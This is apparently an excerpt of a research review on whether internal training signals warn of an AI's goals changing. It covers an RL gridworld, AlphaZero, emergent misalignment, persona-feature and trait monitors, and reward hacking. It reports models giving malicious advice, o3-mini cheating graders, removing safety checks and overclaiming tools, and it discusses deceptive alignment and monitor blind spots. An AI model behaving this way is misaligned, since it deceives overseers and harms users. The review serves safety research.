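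Gradual change inside an agent can also produce a sudden change in what it does. In Brown and Young's model of preferences, if the difference between two objects' scores rises steadily from −4 to 4, the probability of choosing the first object rises from 2% to 98%. About four-fifths of that increase happens while the difference is between −2 and 2. An agent that always picked the object with the higher score would switch completely when the difference crossed zero. Internal measures would be most useful in cases like this, because the change would be visible in the scores before it was visible in the agent's choices.

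Abrupt changes can also look gradual. Suppose an agent has a separate tendency for each of 100 contexts, and each tendency switches abruptly at a different time. The average score on a test covering all the contexts would change by one percentage point at a time, which would look like drift. Whether a goal appears to jump or drift can therefore depend on what researchers measure and how much they average.

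### The cheese gridworld

Elliott and colleagues tested their theory on a simplified version of a game used by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A mouse searches for cheese on a 13 × 13 grid whose outer squares are walls, leaving an open area of 11 × 11. The mouse moves one square at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time.

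The mouse earns a reward of γ^(T−1) for reaching the cheese on step T, where γ is a number below 1 called the discount rate. With γ = 0.98, it earns 0.83 for reaching the cheese in 10 steps and 0.68 in 20, so a shorter path earns more.

In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. The mouse started on a random square. Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. After each batch of episodes, REINFORCE adjusts the weights to make actions more likely the more discounted reward followed them. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly at each checkpoint.

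Most agents went through three policies. At first, the mouse moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then learned to take a shortest path to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it learned to take a shortest path to the cheese. The table shows the chance that a mouse following each policy exactly would reach the cheese from a square away from the walls, along with the mean LLC over 25 runs.

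| Policy | Cheese three squares up and two left | Cheese three squares down and two right | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 31% | 0% | 28 |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 100% | 0% | 126 |
| To the cheese | 100% | 100% | 329 |

The corner policy is easy to mistake for the cheese policy. When the cheese is on a random square, a mouse following the corner policy would find it 29% of the time. Including the episodes with cheese in the corner, the mouse would find the cheese in 57.5% of training episodes, always by a shortest path. Only episodes with the cheese below the mouse or to its right would show that the mouse was heading for the corner. In one example run from Elliott and colleagues, stopping training at step 2,000 would have produced an agent like this.

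Regret stayed nearly flat while an agent followed one policy and fell quickly when the agent moved to the next, and the LLC rose quickly at the same points. Elliott and colleagues call these curves "opposing staircases", and they are the clearest evidence so far that a learned goal can change in jumps.

An agent counted as following an ideal policy if the distance between their action probabilities was less than 15% of the largest possible distance. Cut-offs between 8% and 16% worked reasonably well, and the median time from the corner policy to the cheese policy changed by no more than 25% across that range. Above 16%, the procedure detected the corner policy too early.

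The method requires a list of the policies an agent might learn. Elliott and colleagues could write one because the game is simple and they had seen many trained agents. For a larger system, any list would be incomplete and might omit the goal that mattered most.

Even in this game, agents did not always learn the policies in the same order. All three policies appeared in 23 of the 25 main runs. In an earlier set of experiments, with the cheese in the corner in 32% of episodes and γ = 0.99, some agents went straight from moving up or left at random to seeking the cheese. Because these agents skipped the corner policy, it could not have served as a warning that their goal was about to change.

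The timing of one change was predictable from the training settings. If α is the share of episodes with the cheese on a random square, the number of gradient steps agents took to move from the random policy to the corner policy was roughly

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ)

For the main experiment, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the formula gives about 990 steps. Raising γ to 0.99 increases this to about 1,740. The formula explained 99.3% of the variation, and its largest error was about 9%. But Elliott and colleagues fitted it to agents whose changes they had already observed, so it would be of little use for a goal that nobody had seen an agent acquire.

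### What the LLC adds to the reward curve

The LLC rose as the regret fell, so it gave no advance warning in this experiment. A researcher watching the agent's average reward would have noticed the change at about the same time, with much less computation. Each LLC estimate used five sampling runs of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 game levels per step, or 144 million levels in total.

Some evidence suggests that the LLC contains information the regret does not. Elliott and colleagues rejected a linear relationship between the two (p ≈ 0.0001), though the regret could still determine the LLC through a nonlinear one. Stronger evidence is that the LLC often declined slowly while an agent kept to the corner or cheese policy and its behaviour and regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this decline as the network finding a simpler way to carry out the same policy. An alarm that responded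 to every change in the LLC would also go off for these simplifications.

The total size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, with no jumps when the policy changed, so it would not have worked as an alternative that needs less compute.

Whether the LLC rises or falls is also a poor guide to whether a new goal is better. It fell as networks learned the intended rule in the grokking experiments of Cullen and colleagues, but rose as agents learned the intended goal in the cheese game. An alarm would have to respond to both rises and falls, and someone would then have to investigate what had changed.

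That is because the LLC measures how complex a policy is, not which goal it pursues. In a mirror image of the game, the favoured corner would be at the top right. Reversing the network's weights from left to right would give an agent that heads for that corner and has the same LLC as the original, even though the two agents would go to opposite sides of the grid.

### Estimates from episodes that do not separate the goals

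The most interesting result for early warning comes from estimating the LLC only on episodes where the cheese is in the top-left corner. The corner and cheese policies both earn the maximum reward there, so both have zero regret. If the LLC still differs between the two policies, an internal measure could detect a change of goal that doesn't affect the reward in those episodes.

An agent that heads for the cheese would plausibly have a higher LLC than one that always heads for the corner. The corner-seeking agent has little need to process the position of the cheese, so the weights that would do this can vary freely. The cheese-seeking agent uses those weights even when the cheese is in the corner. Disturbing them could send it the wrong way, and this sensitivity would raise its LLC.

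In the first version of their paper, Elliott and colleagues reported such a difference for 23 agents, trained with slightly different settings from those in the main experiment above. The average LLC on these episodes was 103 for the corner policy and 246 for the cheese policy. They presented this as evidence that the LLC detects changes in the underlying algorithm, not only in performance.

But the estimates for the cheese policy varied widely, with a reported spread of 149, compared with 34 for the corner policy. If these are standard deviations and the estimates are independent and roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen agent following the cheese policy would have a lower LLC than one following the corner policy about one time in six. This would make it hard to set a threshold for a single run.

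The revised version of the paper reports this result only in an appendix and no longer mentions it in the conclusion. Elliott and colleagues now say the change is often visible as either a spike in the LLC or a change in its slope. They also say that these estimates vary much more, both within and between runs, than those from the full range of episodes, and suggest that better sampling settings might help.

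Even if the estimates were precise, they would not show that the LLC can detect a goal change that leaves the training reward unaffected. These agents trained on episodes with the cheese outside the corner, which rewarded them for going to the cheese instead of the corner. Leaving those episodes out of the measurement does not remove their effect on training. In a closer test, researchers would take one group of agents that seeks the cheese and another that seeks the corner, and continue training both with the cheese always in the corner. They could then check whether either group's goal changed and whether the LLC changed first.

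In the same game, agents trained with the cheese always in the corner learned to seek the corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that every training method they tried in this game earned high reward on levels where the cheese and the corner are in the same place. That reward would have been high whichever goal an agent had learned. On levels where they are in different places, the agents that neglected the cheese could still reach the corner.

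### Earlier goals that persist

In the cheese game, agents stopped heading for the corner after they learned to seek the cheese. But Brown and Young's maze agents still had preferences from the first stage of training after the second stage.

The difference probably has to do with whether training penalized the old goal. When the cheese was below the mouse or to its right, heading for the corner reduced the mouse's reward. A maze agent that had learned to prefer crosses lost no reward by keeping that preference if its second stage of training contained only diamonds. So training can add a new goal without replacing the old one. A test that checked only whether the agent still went to crosses would give the same result before and after the change.

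Brown and Young also found that reversing the order of two goals that shared a colour or shape could significantly change the agent's final preferences. This makes it harder to choose a reference point, because two agents could train on the same pair of goals and end up with different preferences, and neither would be the obvious standard for judging the other.

Their method of predicting preferences assumes that an agent's values change through many small updates, which is closer to drift than to jumps. But the method's accuracy isn't evidence for drift, because a sudden switch could lead to the same final preferences.

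### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a much more capable agent, shows both sudden and gradual change. It learns chess by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes at many checkpoints to test whether they could read human chess concepts from the activations of each layer.

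Many of the concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when the network's choice of moves also changed rapidly and dramatically. This looks like a jump, and Elliott and colleagues cite the study as an example of learning in stages. But the study gives little support for using internal changes as an early warning, because the concepts and the moves changed together.

McGrath and colleagues used human chess concepts to try to predict the AlphaZero network's estimate of how good each position is. Early in training, the estimate depended mainly on material, the total worth of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important only relatively late.

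A detector could easily misclassify this as a change of goal. A player who starts to care less about capturing pieces and more about protecting the king still wants to win. Training rewarded AlphaZero for winning throughout, so the simplest explanation is that it learned better ways to win. To tell whether its goal had changed, researchers would need positions where what it newly values conflicts with winning.

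McGrath and colleagues also point out that their probes show only a correlation between a concept and the network's activations, not that the network uses the concept. When they repeated the analysis on a second training run, concepts developed in a very similar way. Researchers might therefore be able to detect drift by comparing a new run with an earlier one, but only if the earlier run had turned out well.

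McGrath and colleagues tracked concepts that help a player win in AlphaZero, and Elliott and colleagues tracked behaviour and overall complexity in the cheese game, so neither study provides direct evidence of how a goal develops inside a network. The missing experiment is to identify an internal representation of a goal and follow it through training while testing what the agent pursues.

### Stated values during post-training

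For language models, the best evidence comes from the opinions they express. After learning from large amounts of text, these models usually go through post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' opinions changed during supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn from example answers, and preference optimization, in which they learn from pairs of answers with one marked as better.

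They used four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their test had 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic to get the model's stance on it. They checked 100 of the ratings by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

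Stances changed most during supervised fine-tuning, often very early. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificially generated instructions, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

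Developers generally use WildChat and Alpaca to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also moved towards the opinions in the data. Bhatia and colleagues found that 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. They also mention a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others that reports a similar pattern for safety properties.

The measurements are too coarse to show whether this early change, which may look like a jump, was sudden. With WildChat, Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, so they could not see how stances changed between checkpoints. Each topic average also combines 50 questions, so it would change gradually even if the model changed its answer to each question abruptly but at a different time.

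Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimization with standard datasets barely changed the models' stances, because the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar opinions. The changes were generally smaller than those from fine-tuning on WildChat, but some were a little larger than "barely" suggests. On climate change, for example, the SimPO algorithm raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27.

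They then took 9,453 prompts from the same standard datasets and had a language model write two new answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the change on immigration depended on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | What limits the change | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model | 0.00 |
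| SimPO | Little further pressure once the better answer leads by a set margin | 0.15 |
| DPO | Comparison with the fine-tuned model's probabilities | 0.53 |

PPO training uses the fine-tuned model as a reference point and penalizes the new model for moving away from it. The strength of the penalty determines how far the new model can move. When Bhatia and colleagues weakened the penalty, the model's stances could drift further. This kind of control limits drift without anyone having to detect it, but it also preserves any unwanted values the model had after fine-tuning.

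These measurements all track behaviour, so they cannot show whether an internal signal would have changed earlier. A stated opinion is also weak evidence of a learned goal, because a model could give neutral answers about immigration and still favour one side when it carries out a task. And a fixed set of questions can miss changes in areas it does not cover. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects, which a test of opinions on 11 topics might not reveal.

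## What moves first when fine-tuning makes a language model misaligned

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This is probably the closest thing in language models to an agent whose goal changes during training. The fine-tuning usually takes a few hundred steps or fewer, so researchers can save a checkpoint every few steps and look for anything that changes before the malicious answers appear.

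Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that it extended beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice from one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, and every field they tried produced broad misalignment. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not produce this misalignment. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers also misaligned o3-mini, a reasoning model.

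### Why this may not be a change of goal

Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 questions. A second language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. This measures what a model writes in a single reply, but not which goal it would pursue if several conflicted.

Most replies from a misaligned model are not malicious. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time on questions outside those fields. These rates could reflect a mixture of tendencies as well as they could a single new goal.

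In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a more ordinary explanation. They ran the original model on the training prompts and several hundred test questions, and measured how far each question's activations lay from the centre of the training data. Questions nearer the centre tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation between distance and harmfulness that averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. A model that had acquired a general malicious goal would presumably pursue it on distant questions too, and its misalignment would depend less on the format of its training data.

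Another possibility is that fine-tuning damages a model's ability to stay in character, including the character of a helpful assistant. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four models fill in a questionnaire about moral values while playing different characters. After training on insecure code, the models' answers varied 55% more between characters, and their consistency within each character fell by 65%. Training on secure code barely changed the variation between characters and reduced consistency by less.

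The score is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that other researchers found the score changes substantially when a different judge or threshold grades the same answers, and that it does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. An internal signal that moved before emergent misalignment would therefore show that researchers can anticipate a broad change in generalization, but not necessarily a change of goal.

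### A sudden turn in a rank-1 adapter

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W frozen and trains a small addition to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are narrow matrices, r is their rank, and α scales the addition. When r is 1, A is a single row and B a single column, so the adapter can respond to only one direction in its input and change its output along only one direction. Researchers can therefore follow everything it learns by tracking these two vectors.

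Edward Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix is enough to cause emergent misalignment. They also reported a sharp transition during training, in which the adapter's vectors turned towards a new direction. To find such a turn at step t, one compares the vector v at that step with its values five steps earlier and five steps later:

cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

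Suppose a vector with two entries moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 0). The earlier and later positions lie in opposite directions from the middle point, so the cosine is −1. If the vector instead goes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), it turns at a right angle and the cosine is 0. If it goes back to (0, 0), the cosine is 1. A peak in this curve therefore marks a turn. Because the formula uses a value from five steps later, the peak could serve as a warning only if the turn came more than five steps before the behaviour changed.

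In 2025, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch measured how much the distribution of a model's outputs differs between stages of fine-tuning. They found that behaviour shifted after the norm, or length, of the gradient peaked. The peak would be a convenient warning if this order held generally, because training software already computes the gradient.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on both internal signals. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Training alternated between risky and safe answers over three phases, starting with risky answers in some runs and safe answers in others. The researchers used rank-1 and rank-32 adapters and saved a checkpoint every five steps. To measure misalignment, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score them for alignment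 and coherence.

Rao and colleagues reproduced the basic effect, misaligning the model in a first phase of training on risky answers. After only 40 examples of safe answers, the model seemed aligned again, and it stayed aligned even when it trained on risky answers a second time. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, a second risky phase could misalign the model. Response length therefore explains much of the apparent realignment and the resistance that followed, but not the original misalignment, which appeared before the model had trained on any of the long safe answers.

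Rao and colleagues' internal results are harder to interpret. The rotation measure spiked at about step 200 in the first risky phase with the rank-1 adapter. They do not count this spike as a warning because it did not correlate with the rise in misaligned answers. However, they compared the rotation of the rank-1 adapter with the misalignment scores of the rank-32 one. The two adapters had different sizes and learning rates, so there is no reason to expect them to change at the same step. A better test would compare the rotation with the misalignment scores they also collected for the rank-1 adapter.

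They also point out that the spike did not recur in later phases. If those curves come from runs with the original, longer safe answers, the model did not become misaligned in its second risky phase, and a working signal should not have spiked there. A more serious problem is that they found the rotation measure went up and down throughout training, with larger swings in later phases, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. An alarm based on a single peak would probably go off many times.

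### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for a more interpretable signal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a sparse dictionary of features from a model's activations. Theirs had 2.1 million features and came from GPT-4o before any post-training. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions, and find the 1,000 features whose average strength increased most.
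2. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations and check whether its answers become misaligned.
3. Subtract the direction from the misaligned models' activations and check whether their answers improve.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining features are strongest.

This left ten features. The most influential activates most strongly on speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. Adding it to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. In their main comparison, the increase in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The interventions also causally link the feature to the behaviour, a link the LLC lacks.

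Experiments that mixed good and bad training data gave the result most relevant to early warning. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona became substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only with a larger share of bad examples; 25% was enough for health advice and 75% for code.

So the feature was active in models that passed the behavioural test. But these were separate models that had finished training on different mixtures, not checkpoints from one run. They show that the feature is more sensitive than the score to a small amount of bad data. The feature and the score might still rise at the same step in a run that ends up misaligned, so these results don't establish any lead time.

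The main score is also a coarse baseline because it counts only answers above a threshold. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviours in the code mixtures, the tendency to write vulnerable code rose before other kinds of misbehaviour. Someone watching for insecure code would have noticed a change before the main score moved.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* uses a finer measure that could provide a fairer comparison. It measures how much fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer relative to a fixed aligned answer to the same question. For example, if the misaligned answer's log-probability is 3 below the aligned answer's before fine-tuning and 2.5 below it afterwards, the shift is 0.5, although the model still prefers the aligned answer. Across the three models, the shift was positive in 149 of 150 comparisons on one set of answer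 pairs and in 27 of 30 on a smaller validation set. New answer pairs might give less consistent results, because all the answers came from the model trained on medical advice and the larger set consisted of selected examples. Researchers could compute the shift at every checkpoint to see whether it moves as early as the toxic persona.

Like restricted loss, the toxic persona is a retrospective measure, because Wang and colleagues found it by comparing models they already knew were misaligned. To partly address this, they also ranked features by how much their activity had increased, using only the fine-tuning examples and no questions designed to reveal misalignment. The toxic persona ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and three features related to sarcasm were also in the top 100. A researcher reading through that list would probably have noticed them, but confirming that a feature causes harm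 would still require a test for that harm.

A monitor may need to track features that weaken as well as ones that strengthen. OpenAI's later analysis, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes an "assistant persona" feature whose activity fell more than any other's in misaligned models compared with controls. Restoring that activity brought the misalignment score below 1%.

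It is uncertain how well one direction can work for different kinds of bad data, so a monitor built from one kind could miss misalignment caused by another. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same direction of misalignment. Li and colleagues found this only when the datasets had similar formats. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment. Wang and colleagues chose their features using both code and advice models, which may be why the toxic persona worked for both.

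### A direct test of lead time

Researchers can also choose directions before fine-tuning starts. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed persona vectors. To obtain one, they compare a model's activations when it is instructed to be evil with its activations when it is instructed to be kind. The difference is a direction that researchers can track during training, and finding it does not require a misaligned model.

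Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended this idea to seven traits and measured how early the warnings came. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, find a direction for each trait by comparing activations under instructions to show it and instructions to show its opposite.
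2. Every ten training steps, run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activations have moved along each direction.
3. Turn the seven distances into an estimate of the share of misaligned answers, using a statistical model fitted to earlier fine-tuning runs.
4. Raise an alarm if the estimate is above 6%.

The monitor was fitted on four datasets and tested on three others, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their answers were misaligned. The table compares the monitor with several alternatives on the same checkpoints.

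| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of activation change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven traits were clearly the best at detecting misalignment, but they rarely gave early warning of it. The alarm came before the behaviour crossed 6% in four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was only 0.4 steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. For Llama 3.1 on risky financial advice, the average lead was longer, at ten steps.

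The monitor may lack lead time partly because Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to estimate the share of misaligned answers at the current checkpoint, which means an early alarm would count as an error. All five false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous. A monitor fitted to predict misalignment 20 or 30 steps ahead might give more warning, if the activations contain that information.

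The study has better evidence on false alarms than most of the grokking work. No run that stayed below 6% set off the alarm, although those runs used a dataset of number sequences that changed the models relatively little. A harder test used extreme-sports questions with either dangerous or harmless answers. In Llama, harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far as dangerous ones did but raised the monitor's estimate only 21% as much, so the combination of traits provides information beyond the overall amount of change. Across all four models, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints.

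However, the monitor does not transfer reliably. Without refitting, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and refitting did not make it reliable. The monitor measures drift from the starting model, so it works only if that model is aligned.

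The monitor could save money even without giving much advance warning. Once fitted, it needs only the activations from 115 prompts at each checkpoint, so developers could reserve the slower behavioural tests for checkpoints it flags.

### Bad answers in the training domain come first

Behaviour may give an earlier warning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) studied which kinds of misbehaviour appear first. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical or mathematical data that was correct, mildly misaligned or strongly misaligned. Every two training steps, they scored the model's answers from 0 to 100 for hallucination (making up facts) and for malice.

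In the medical runs with bad data, the hallucination score rose from step 2, while malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16. *Emergent Misalignment* reports a lead of about 18 to 22 checkpoints in its abstract, but these onsets are only six or seven checkpoints apart. A lead of 18 checkpoints would be 36 steps, but by step 20 the malice score had already reached 31 with mildly misaligned data and 47 with strongly misaligned data.

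Even a six-checkpoint warning would cover most of the time before malice appeared, but it would leave only 12 to 14 steps in which to act. An alarm based on hallucination would also have given a false warning in the mathematical runs, where hallucination rose above 60 while malice stayed below 0.75. Park and colleagues tested only one model and did not try stopping a run when hallucination rose.

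Hallucination probably comes first because it is close to what the bad data teaches. A model that learns to give false medical advice will make up facts before it does anything more general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports the same order for insecure code. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task before emergent misalignment appeared. One DeepSeek run had fully learned to write insecure code at step 8 of 40, its last checkpoint without broad misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

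These results suggest a gap between learning the narrow task and becoming broadly misaligned, which a developer could use without any internal measure. But the researchers found the last safe checkpoint by testing every checkpoint for misalignment, so a developer can't tell from the 93% average when to stop a new run. Some models also learned the task without ever becoming broadly misaligned. High performance on bad data shows that a run is at risk, but the developer could learn much the same by reading the data.

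### Why training continues to the broad solution

If a model can learn the narrow task first, we need to explain why further training makes it broadly misaligned. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues argued that broad misalignment is easier to learn than misalignment confined to one task. In their account, the broad solution is more efficient because it fits the training data with smaller weights, and it is also more robust to perturbation. Varma and colleagues similarly explain grokking by circuit efficiency, but in grokking the more efficient circuit is the one researchers want.

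Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one dataset, looking for runs that learned the bad answers equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, which supports the idea that training favours the broad solution. Other training methods might still reach a narrow one.

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in GPT-4o. When they artificially strengthened the toxic persona before any fine-tuning, the model's loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. A model that already contains this persona can fit bad advice by becoming more like it, and it then picks up the persona's other habits too. Li and colleagues dispute this explanation because prompting a model to play an evil character did not reproduce their distance pattern. In their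 view, fine-tuning changes the model's answers to questions similar to the training data and does not switch the model to a new persona.

On either view, much of the outcome is predictable from the starting model. The change in loss from strengthening the toxic persona, averaged over a whole dataset, predicted well whether the advice was correct or incorrect. Zhang and colleagues also predicted alignment scores after fine-tuning from the original model's activations on the test questions. A developer could use such measurements to reject a dataset or choose which questions to test, but not to predict the step at which the behaviour will change.

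### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the task, is a more realistic route to misalignment than training on malicious advice, which few developers would do deliberately. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in coding environments from the company's production training. Scores on their misalignment tests rose sharply at about the time the model learned to hack. A developer tracking how often the model cheated would therefore have seen a change at about the time the broader misbehaviour appeared.

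In the OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, a version of o3-mini learned to cheat on programming tests about 80% of the time because its grader did not notice. Its score on the 44 questions stayed at 0%, but during training it became more likely to claim to have answers that required tools it lacked, and to remove safety checks when doing so helped it complete a task. Both tendencies declined in a comparison model with a stricter grader.

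Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating. This model scored 0% on the main test as well, but it was more deceptive on other tests, and its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. The feature's activity therefore indicated a problem that the main test missed. However, they report the feature's activity for the finished GPT-4o models and the rise in deception for o3-mini during training. Measuring both at every checkpoint of the same run would show whether the feature becomes more active before deception increases.

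## What a warning of a change in goals would have to detect

Researchers can check the toxic persona feature or the seven-trait monitor against a model's answers to a few dozen questions. They may have no such check for a change of goal, because an agent's trainers may not know which goal it has acquired, or which situation would make it behave differently from an agent with the intended goal.

### Differences between a circuit and a goal

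Nanda and colleagues knew the correct answer to every addition problem. They could analyze the trained network to find its mechanism, and the later fall in test loss confirmed that excluded loss had tracked a real change in the network.

Someone monitoring an agent during training doesn't yet know what the finished mechanism will look like. Reverse-engineering agents from earlier runs would help only if the new agent ends up with a similar goal, but a warning matters most when it ends up with a different one.

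An agent can also have several goals at once. Brown and Young's maze agents could have preferences for red objects, crosses and diamonds at the same time, whereas one circuit accounted for nearly all of the addition network's performance on unseen pairs. Suppose an agent's preference for crosses stays at 3 while its preference for diamonds rises steadily from 0 to 4 over 4,000 steps. The new preference starts forming from the first step but overtakes the old one only at step 3,000. Researchers would have to decide which of these moments counts as the change of goal before they could say whether a warning came early or late.

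The lack of a later test is harder to work around. If the agent behaves the same way throughout training and differently only after deployment, nobody can measure a warning's lead time during training or tell a true alarm from a false one.

### Reasons to try anyway

Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who also work on the LLC, have argued for developmental interpretability, which studies structures in a network as they form instead of starting from the finished network. Barez and colleagues list it as one of six research orientations in the field. If goals do change in short transitions, an alarm would narrow the search to what differs between two neighbouring checkpoints. It might also come early enough for a small correction to change the outcome.

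Barez and colleagues also argue that training and testing a model's behaviour does not reliably protect against deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal. A better behavioural test might not help, since such a system could recognize that it was being tested.

Even without deception, a wrong goal may not show up in the reward curve. According to the free energy formula that Elliott and colleagues extended to reinforcement learning, a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler of two policies when its LLC is lower by more than n/log n times the reward it gives up per episode, where n is the number of episodes. In their cheese game, the corner policy had an LLC about 200 lower than the cheese policy. With 1.4 million episodes, n/log n is about 99,000, so the learner would prefer a policy that much simpler if it gave up less than about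 0.002 in reward per episode. A difference that small would be easy to miss among the ordinary fluctuations of a reward curve, though the calculation is only a rough guide to ordinary training.

Elliott and colleagues give a more worrying example. Acquiring resources is useful in many environments, and a single policy of acquiring them may be simpler than a separate policy for each environment. Training could then favour the resource-seeking policy even though it earns slightly less reward.

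### Looking for the object an agent pursues

The research agenda *High-level interpretability* (2023) proposes detecting an agent's objective directly. It defines an objective as the criterion by which the agent's internal process selects actions that lead to its target. An agent that walks straight to cheese in an unfamiliar maze must use the cheese's location somewhere in that process. If researchers could find that information, they might learn the target before the agent reached it.

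The agenda tests this idea on three networks with the same architecture. The first was trained with cheese spread over a large part of the maze and goes to the cheese. The second was trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner and goes to that corner, ignoring cheese elsewhere. The third has random weights. For each network, the researchers fitted probes to the activations from about 1,500 maze images and tested how well the probes could read off the positions of objects.

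In the middle and later layers, the cheese's position was easier to read in the cheese-seeking agent than in the other two. A red gem, which that agent had no reason to seek, was about as hard to locate in its activations as in those of the random network. The researchers had predicted both results, but they describe their experiments as exploratory rather than rigorous.

The method could miss a switch from seeking cheese to avoiding it, because an agent that avoids cheese also needs to know where it is, so the probe's accuracy might not change. The method also could not detect the goal of reaching the top-right corner, because all three networks encoded that position. The CoinRun agent learned this kind of goal by mistake. A probe might still show that information about the cheese was fading, which would suggest that the agent was losing the intended goal, even if the probe could not detect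 the new one.

A more basic problem with using these probes in a game is that fitting one for the cheese's position requires mazes in which the cheese moves. Anyone who has such mazes can also run the agent in them and watch where it goes. The probe would add information only if it changed before the agent's choices did. *High-level interpretability* tested only agents that had finished training, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

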